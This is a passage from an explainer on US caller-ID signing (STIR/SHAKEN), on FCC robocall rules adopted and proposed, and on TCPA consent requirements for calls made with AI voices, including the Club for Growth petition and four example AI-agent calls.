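A good grade also doesn't make the agent's call legal, since US law has separate rules on consent to calls with artificial voices.

### How many calls arrive signed

The largest US carriers had to adopt STIR/SHAKEN by the end of June 2021, and nearly all other phone companies by the end of 2023. Many calls still arrive without a signature.

According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), 28.2% of calls arrived with an A that month, 3.9% with a B and 8.9% with a C. The other 59% had no valid grade. TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its figures cover calls its customers received from other phone companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 45% of all call traffic carried an A in early 2026. The figures probably differ because they cover different sets of phone companies.

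TNS (2025), which sells robocall detection, found that 84% of calls between seven top carriers were signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls from smaller carriers.

Much of this gap comes from older equipment. The token travels in a SIP message, and older, non-IP phone networks don't use SIP. If the calling provider signs Ana's call but one carrier along the way uses a non-IP network, the token is lost there and the restaurant's carrier receives the call unsigned.

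TransNexus suspects that some dishonest companies send calls through non-IP networks to remove the signature that identifies them. The recipient's carrier then can't see who signed the call, and investigators have to trace it back one company at a time.

A robocaller can also get an A without faking anything, by renting numbers and using them until people block them. The phone company correctly confirms that its customer may use the number, just as DMARC correctly passes a spammer who uses their own domain. Another method is a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and turns internet calls into ordinary mobile calls. The mobile carrier assigned those numbers, so it may well give the calls an A. In its report for 2026, TNS names SIM boxes as one reason for declining trust in A-level calls.

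The FCC must report to Congress every three years on how well the technology works. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC concluded that STIR/SHAKEN authenticates caller ID effectively when companies implement it as designed. That finding is limited, since many of the complaints are about companies that don't. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises what companies and others told the FCC for one of these reports. Eight commenters cited non-IP networks as a weakness, and five cited A grades that callers didn't deserve.

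Its effect on the number of robocalls is even harder to measure. The Congressional Research Service reports that STIR/SHAKEN is credited with a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but cautions that call volumes vary for other reasons. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, including legal ones such as appointment reminders. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that the volume of signed robocalls had stayed mostly level for six months.

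Some scammers may have moved to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

### What the FCC has adopted and what it has proposed

The FCC votes to "adopt" a proposal before it asks for public comment, so headlines can make draft rules look final. TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* (2026) is about rules that were still proposals.

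| Measure | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may sign for a phone company | Adopted | In force since September 2025 |
| Verified caller names for A-level calls | Proposed | October 2025 |
| Certification by internet phone companies that get numbers directly | Adopted | December 2025 |
| Detailed checks on customers | Proposed | April 2026 |
| Detailed checks on other phone companies, and stricter attestation | Proposed | May 2026 |
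| Tighter entry to the Robocall Mitigation Database | Proposed | July 2026 |
| Public scorecard for phone companies | Proposed | September 2026 |
| Ban on direct access to numbers for Chinese state telecom companies | Adopted | November 2026 |

#### Signing by contractors

Small phone companies often pay another company to sign their calls. The Federal Register (2025) describes "hosted" services, which run the signing software in the cloud, and "carrier" services, in which a carrier further along the route signs the calls. If a contractor used its own certificate, the recipient's phone company would see the contractor's name instead of the name of the company that knew the caller.

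The FCC still allows contractors to sign calls, but the phone company must choose the grade itself and the contractor must use the phone company's certificate. The FCC (2025) required compliance by 18 September 2025. A calling provider for AI agents can therefore outsource the signing software, but it must still choose each call's grade based on what it knows.

#### Customers and grades

Phone companies must already know their customers and take effective steps to stop them from making illegal calls, but the FCC's rules don't specify how. The April 2026 proposal would require them to collect particular information before a customer could make calls, and to verify it. They would also have to recheck it if something looked suspicious and keep the records for four years after the customer left, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating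 providers* (2026).

These checks might not have stopped the fake Biden calls. Life Corporation was a real company, and Lingo could have confirmed its identity and still signed a call from a number that Life Corporation had no right to use. The May proposal would address this more directly by putting the three grades into the FCC's own rules, with requirements for each and a list of grades that companies must not give. It would also make the caller's phone company directly responsible for choosing the grade.

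TransNexus' *Flood of comments received for FCC's proposed KYC rules* argues that a company can't honestly give a call an A-level attestation without knowing its customer well. It also reports that a small number of companies sign many robocalls and seem determined to continue. Stricter rules might not change these companies' behaviour, but they would make it easier for the FCC to punish them.

#### Upstream companies and the database

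A phone company can also take calls from another phone company, its upstream provider. Under the May proposal, the receiving company would have to collect and verify information about each upstream provider, monitor its traffic, and cut it off if it was probably a source of illegal calls. This would give every company on the route a reason to avoid careless upstream providers. The proposal would also require carriers to sign unsigned calls that reach them from non-IP networks. More calls would be signed, but this wouldn't restore a lost A-level attestation, because the new signer usually wouldn't know the caller.

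The FCC's strongest existing tool is the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register with more than 11,000 filings. Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies in the register, so removal cuts a company off from the US network. The FCC removed more than 1,300 companies in August 2025. In September 2026, the FCC (2026) removed another 14 and gave other companies two days to start blocking their calls.

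The owner of a removed company can try to register a new one. The July proposal aims to keep such companies from registering or returning. *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* (Law360) reports that 49 attorneys general have sent the FCC suggestions for improving the database. *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC also wants to publish ratings of how well phone companies protect people from illegal robocalls, so that customers can compare them.

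#### Names on the screen

Phone companies can currently show a tick for a call with an A-level attestation without showing who is calling. Under the FCC's October 2025 proposal, a company that tells the phone about an A-level attestation would also have to send the caller's verified identity, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025). Christensen (2026), in *Beyond the Banners*, sees this as part of a shift from blocking bad calls to building a phone network around verified identity.

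For Ana's call, the restaurant's phone might show the name of the agent's operator. That would be more useful than a tick, but the restaurant still wouldn't know who wanted the table. The name could also be wrong, because a phone company that gives an A without checking the number might not check the name either.

#### Direct access to numbers

Internet phone companies can rent numbers from a carrier or, with the FCC's permission, get them directly from the national numbering system. Direct access is much cheaper, according to AsiaOne's *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026). It also suits robocallers, who need a steady supply of new numbers as people block the old ones.

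The FCC already required new applicants for direct access to certify that they followed its robocall rules. In December 2025, it extended the requirement to companies that had received permission before it existed (FCC, 2025).

On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to ban China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). The FCC said the order would keep numbers away from "bad actors" behind illegal robocalls. China's commerce ministry called the ban malicious and without factual basis (The Straits Times, *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access*, 2026).

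The ban may do more to protect national security than to reduce robocalls. The FCC had already barred the three companies from providing international phone service to the United States, and robocallers can still rent numbers from other companies. The ban would have made no difference in New Hampshire, because the caller displayed someone else's number and both companies in the chain were American.

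### France and the United Kingdom

In the United States, an unsigned call can still go through, but since October 2024, French law has required phone companies to authenticate calling numbers with a system based on STIR/SHAKEN and to cut off calls that fail. This gives companies a stronger reason to sign, but it also means a technical fault can stop a genuine call.

In February 2024 the United Kingdom's regulator, Ofcom, decided not to introduce a signing system for the time being. It has concentrated on other measures, such as getting phone companies to block calls from abroad that falsely display British numbers. Blocking these calls is much simpler than signing every call, but it doesn't help when the caller is in the same country as the victim, as Kramer was. The French system wouldn't have stopped Kramer's calls either if a French phone company had signed them as carelessly as Lingo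 did.

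## The Club for Growth petition: when an AI voice may call

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI-generated voices on cellphones without the recipient's consent. It wanted the change in time for the midterm elections on 3 November. The change would have benefited every political caller, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

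The petition was about whether a caller may use an artificial voice to phone somebody who hasn't agreed to it. Call signing doesn't settle this, because a phone company's signature attests to the caller's right to use a number, not to the recipient's consent.

### The rule on artificial voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, or TCPA, bans calls to cellphones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has given prior express consent. The ban doesn't cover emergency calls or calls that the FCC exempts. The law separately restricts autodialers, machines that use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers and then dial them. An AI agent that phones one restaurant isn't an autodialer, but the law still covers the call because the agent's voice is artificial.

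In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden robocall, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Commissioner Anna M. Gomez supported the ruling and noted that AI could also help combat robocalls (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2024). The ruling confirmed that a caller who uses an AI voice needs the same consent as one who plays a recording, but it didn't ban AI voices.

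The rules are looser for home landlines, where the FCC has exempted noncommercial calls, including political ones, from the consent requirement since 1992. Public Citizen therefore warned in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem* that the 2024 ruling, which it welcomed, would protect voters only in part.

### Consent, identification and opt-outs

The consent a caller needs depends on what the call is for:

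| Call to a cellphone with an artificial voice | What the caller needs |
|---|---|
| Emergency warning | No consent |
| Call the FCC has exempted, such as a delivery notice | No consent, if the caller meets the FCC's conditions |
| Other call without advertising, such as a political message | Prior express consent, which can be spoken |
| Call that contains advertising | Prior express consent in writing |

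People can give spoken consent without noticing. According to *What Political Callers and Texters Need to Know about the TCPA*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, the FCC treats giving someone a phone number without limiting its use as consent to calls from them. A campaign can therefore send recorded calls to a volunteer who wrote a cellphone number on its sign-up sheet, but generally not to a voter whose number it got elsewhere.

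Even with consent, an artificial or recorded message must state at the beginning who is responsible for the call, and must give a phone number during or after the message. A sales call must also let the recipient opt out by speaking or pressing a key.

Recipients can withdraw consent in any reasonable way, and the caller then has up to ten business days to stop. A further rule would make one opt-out cover all of a caller's automated calls and texts, even on unrelated subjects. The FCC (2026) has postponed that rule more than once, most recently to January 2027.

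Recipients can sue for $500 a call, and a court can triple this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A campaign that made 10,000 calls without consent could owe between $5 million and $15 million.

### The case for the petition

Club for Growth proposed roughly the same rules for political callers that already apply to their landline calls. Each caller could call a number up to three times in any 30 days, at no charge to the recipient. It would also have to offer an automated way to opt out and keep its own do-not-call list.

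This last condition comes from the TCPA itself. The FCC can waive its own consent rule, but not an act of Congress. But it can exempt calls to cellphones if the recipient isn't charged, so Club for Growth needed an exemption as well as a waiver, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026).

The group said AI callers could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. It also argued that the current rules "chill important political speech". The Institute for Free Speech (2025) had made a similar argument about political text messages the year before. It said that the prospect of winning up to $1,500 per message gives partisan opponents a reason to bring even weak lawsuits, and that the cost of defending them discourages campaigns from speaking.

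Club for Growth's president, David McIntosh, likewise told Reuters that political speech deserved the same treatment the FCC already gives calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments (*US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election*, 2026).

The comparison is weaker than it sounds. A bank or clinic using its exemption may not advertise and may call only a number that its customer or patient provided, whereas Club for Growth wanted to call people who had never given it a number. The exempt calls also concern something the recipient is already involved in.

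The comparison with landlines is a better argument. A campaign can play a recorded message to a couple's landline but not to their daughter's cellphone, even if all three are equally interested in the election. In 1991 cellphone users commonly paid for incoming calls, which gave Congress a reason to protect them more. Few pay for them now, though a cellphone can interrupt its owner almost anywhere.

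*Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) complicates the free-speech argument. In that case, political callers challenged the TCPA's ban because Congress had exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption unconstitutionally favoured one kind of speech, but it struck down the exemption and kept the ban. An exemption for political calls would also depend on what the caller talks about, so opponents could attack it on the same ground. Club for Growth could reply that the exemptions for banks and deliveries have that flaw too, but a court that agreed might abolish those exemptions instead of adding another.

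### The objections

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" in an interview for AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *'The Risk Here Is Severe'* (2026) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called the risk severe.

Rouzer (2026) argues in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, that the limit of three calls is meaningless because so many campaigns, committees and nonprofits could each make three. Twenty groups could make 60 calls to the same person in a month. The recipient would also have trouble enforcing the limit, because signatures on five calls from five numbers don't show whether one group made them all.

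Rouzer also objects that callers could continue for ten days after someone asked them to stop. A voter who opted out on 24 October might still get calls on election day. This is a smaller problem, because a group that had already called once could make only two more calls that month, and the ordinary rule allows ten business days.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that unwanted political calls are just as disruptive as other unwanted calls, and that nobody has a workable definition of a political call. If a caller asked for an opinion on energy policy and then mentioned a solar-panel company, for example, the FCC would have to decide whether the call was still exempt.

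Other objections are specific to AI. The petition would cover live conversations as well as recordings. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that an AI system might make false promises about a candidate or mislead voters with incomplete information. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology added that voters might not know what the agent did with whatever they told it.

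Harper also fears that the exemption would weaken a deterrent to deceiving or intimidating voters. Laws against both would still apply, but they can be hard to enforce, as the acquittal of Steve Kramer, who arranged the fake Biden calls, suggests. The consent rule is simpler because the FCC doesn't have to prove that a message was false. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to majority-Black areas falsely warning that people who voted by mail could face arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA for calling cellphones without consent.

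Club for Growth answered that its calls aren't robocalls. That may be fair in everyday speech, since the calls are two-way conversations, but it doesn't help much under the TCPA. The consent rule for cellphones doesn't mention robocalls. It applies to any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice, whether or not the recipient can talk back.

### What happened to the petition

The FCC asked for comments on 4 September and accepted replies until 19 October, 15 days before the election. AP reported that a ruling could come in late October. But an FCC spokesperson told Al Jazeera that the agency had no plans to move towards an order and that asking for comments was routine, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period* (2026).

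There is no sign that the FCC has ruled on the petition, either before the election or since. The petition appears to be pending, and the consent requirement therefore still applies to political calls with AI voices.

### The proposal to make AI callers say so

Callers must say who is responsible for an artificial-voice call, but no general federal rule requires them to disclose that the voice is AI. In August 2024 the FCC's commissioners voted 5–0 to seek comment on such a rule. It would have required callers to tell people about their plans to use AI when asking for consent, and to disclose the AI again at the start of each AI-generated call. The Federal Register (2024) published the proposal in September.

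The FCC also proposed to protect people with disabilities who use an AI voice to make their own calls. Without that protection, someone who can't speak might need a friend's consent before calling their cellphone with a synthetic voice.

Industry groups said no new rules were needed, while consumer groups wanted the FCC to focus on the calls most likely to confuse people, according to Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024). EPIC (2024) and other consumer groups distinguished simple appointment reminders from calls in which AI holds a conversation or imitates a particular person, and wanted callers to get explicit consent for the second kind. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reported that political consultants opposed the proposal, while AARP, which represents older Americans, supported it as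 a defence against scams.

The FCC appears to have neither adopted nor formally withdrawn the proposal. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed a bill that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human, which would be less necessary if the FCC had adopted the proposal. Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws in 2026 requiring disclosure in some AI-generated campaign messages, so a political caller may have to disclose its use of AI in some states but not others.

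### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices now carries less weight in court than it did then. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes. The FCC had said that the TCPA didn't cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial court had considered itself bound by that view. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that trial courts in such lawsuits must interpret the law themselves, giving the FCC's opinion appropriate respect but remaining free to disagree with it.

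A company sued over an AI voice can now argue that the FCC was wrong to call the voice artificial. The company would probably lose if software had generated the whole voice. Congress wrote "artificial or prerecorded", so "artificial" must cover something other than recordings, and a synthetic voice is the obvious candidate. A harder case would be a call-centre worker who speaks while software changes their accent, because only part of what the recipient hears comes from a machine.

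The TCPA's wording for home landlines leaves more room for argument. It restricts using an artificial voice "to deliver a message", a phrase that doesn't appear in the rule for cellphones. A company could argue that an agent which asks questions and responds to the answers is having a conversation rather than delivering a message.

The requirement for written consent is more vulnerable to legal challenge. The TCPA requires only "prior express consent", and the FCC added the rule that consent to advertising be in writing. A court that interprets the statute without deferring to the FCC could decide that spoken consent is enough. Judges have already disagreed about another of the FCC's positions, that a text message is a call. In July 2025, a federal court in Illinois rejected it for the part of the law that protects numbers on the Do Not Call list, and one in Oregon accepted it.

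*McLaughlin* also makes it riskier for callers to rely on a favourable FCC interpretation, because a court might reject that interpretation after they have made thousands of calls. An exemption like the one Club for Growth wants should be safer, since Congress explicitly gave the FCC power to grant exemptions. A court could still ask whether the FCC had exceeded that power.

### Four calls

#### An agent books a table

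Whether Ana's agent needs consent to phone a restaurant depends on what kind of phone the restaurant uses. The TCPA's ban on artificial voices covers cellphones, homes and a few protected places such as hospital rooms, but not ordinary business landlines, so the agent doesn't need consent to call one.

A small restaurant may take bookings on the owner's cellphone, and the agent can't tell this from the number. If the number is a cellphone, the agent needs the owner's consent to call. The owner has arguably consented by advertising the number for bookings, since the FCC treats people who release a number as inviting calls to it. But the FCC developed that principle long before software could book a table, and the owner may have expected only human callers. It is unclear how a court would rule.

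It is also unclear whether Ana or the agent's operator made the call. The FCC looks at who took the steps needed to place it, or was so involved that they should count as having placed it. Ana chose the restaurant and the time, but the operator's software dialled the number and did the talking. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court decided that the customer was the one using Amazon's computers, but under a different law. Who made the call affects who would pay the $500 and whose name the agent must give at the start, so it is safest to give both names.

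#### A clinic reminds a patient

Suppose a dental clinic's AI agent calls a patient's cellphone to remind them of an appointment. The patient wrote the number on a registration form, so the clinic has consent for the reminder. The call may also qualify for the FCC's exemption for healthcare calls, which are limited to one minute each and three a week.

The clinic loses this protection if the agent adds that teeth whitening is half price this month, because the call then contains advertising and the clinic needs written consent. A recording mentions an offer only if somebody puts it in the script, but an agent that improvises might add one on its own. The clinic should therefore restrict what the agent may say as well as whom it may call.

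Consent also belongs to the person who gave it, so if the patient has changed numbers, the clinic may reach a stranger who never agreed to the call. Callers can check the Reassigned Numbers Database to see whether a number has been reassigned since they got consent.

#### A company sells solar panels

A solar company that wants its AI agent to call cellphones needs each recipient's written consent to automated sales calls. The company can collect consent online but can't make it a condition of buying something. An existing customer relationship isn't enough, although it can allow a human salesperson to call someone on the Do Not Call list. The agent must also call only during legal hours, typically 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. where the recipient lives.

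Under the FCC's rules, the company can't rely on a customer having said "yes, call me" in a shop. After *McLaughlin*, a court might accept that as consent, but a company that counted on this would risk up to $1,500 per call.

#### An agent answers the phone

A shop's AI agent doesn't need consent under the TCPA to answer a customer's call, because the law restricts making calls. The FCC's 2024 proposal would also have applied only to outgoing calls. Other laws can still apply. Some states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it, and the agent's operator may well record calls.

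The position changes if the connection drops and the agent calls back, because that is an outgoing call with an artificial voice. If the customer gave the agent a number to use, the shop has consent. If the agent copied the number from caller ID, the shop may not have consent, because the FCC said in 1992 that capturing a caller's number without notice doesn't count as permission.

### Signed calls without consent

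Any of these calls can arrive with or without a signature, whatever the law on consent says about it:

| | The recipient has consented | The recipient hasn't consented |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, with an A | The clinic calls a patient from its own number | The solar company calls strangers from a number it rents |
| Unsigned | The clinic's call crosses an older network, which drops the token | The solar company's call crosses the same network |

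The solar company's signed call is unlawful, even though its phone company was right to give it an A. The clinic's unsigned call is lawful, but the patient's phone company may be more likely to label it as spam. If a phone showed a tick for the first call and a warning for the second, it would mislead people about which caller had permission, even though the information about the numbers was correct.

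Phone companies can't easily fix this, because the token has no field for consent. The evidence of consent is usually a form or recording in the caller's own files, which the recipient's phone company never sees. Even if the token had such a field, it would hold the caller's own claim to have consent, much as a crawler's operator can claim to obey robots.txt.

A signature is more useful after the call, when it can help someone trace the caller in order to sue. The caller would then have to produce the consent form.
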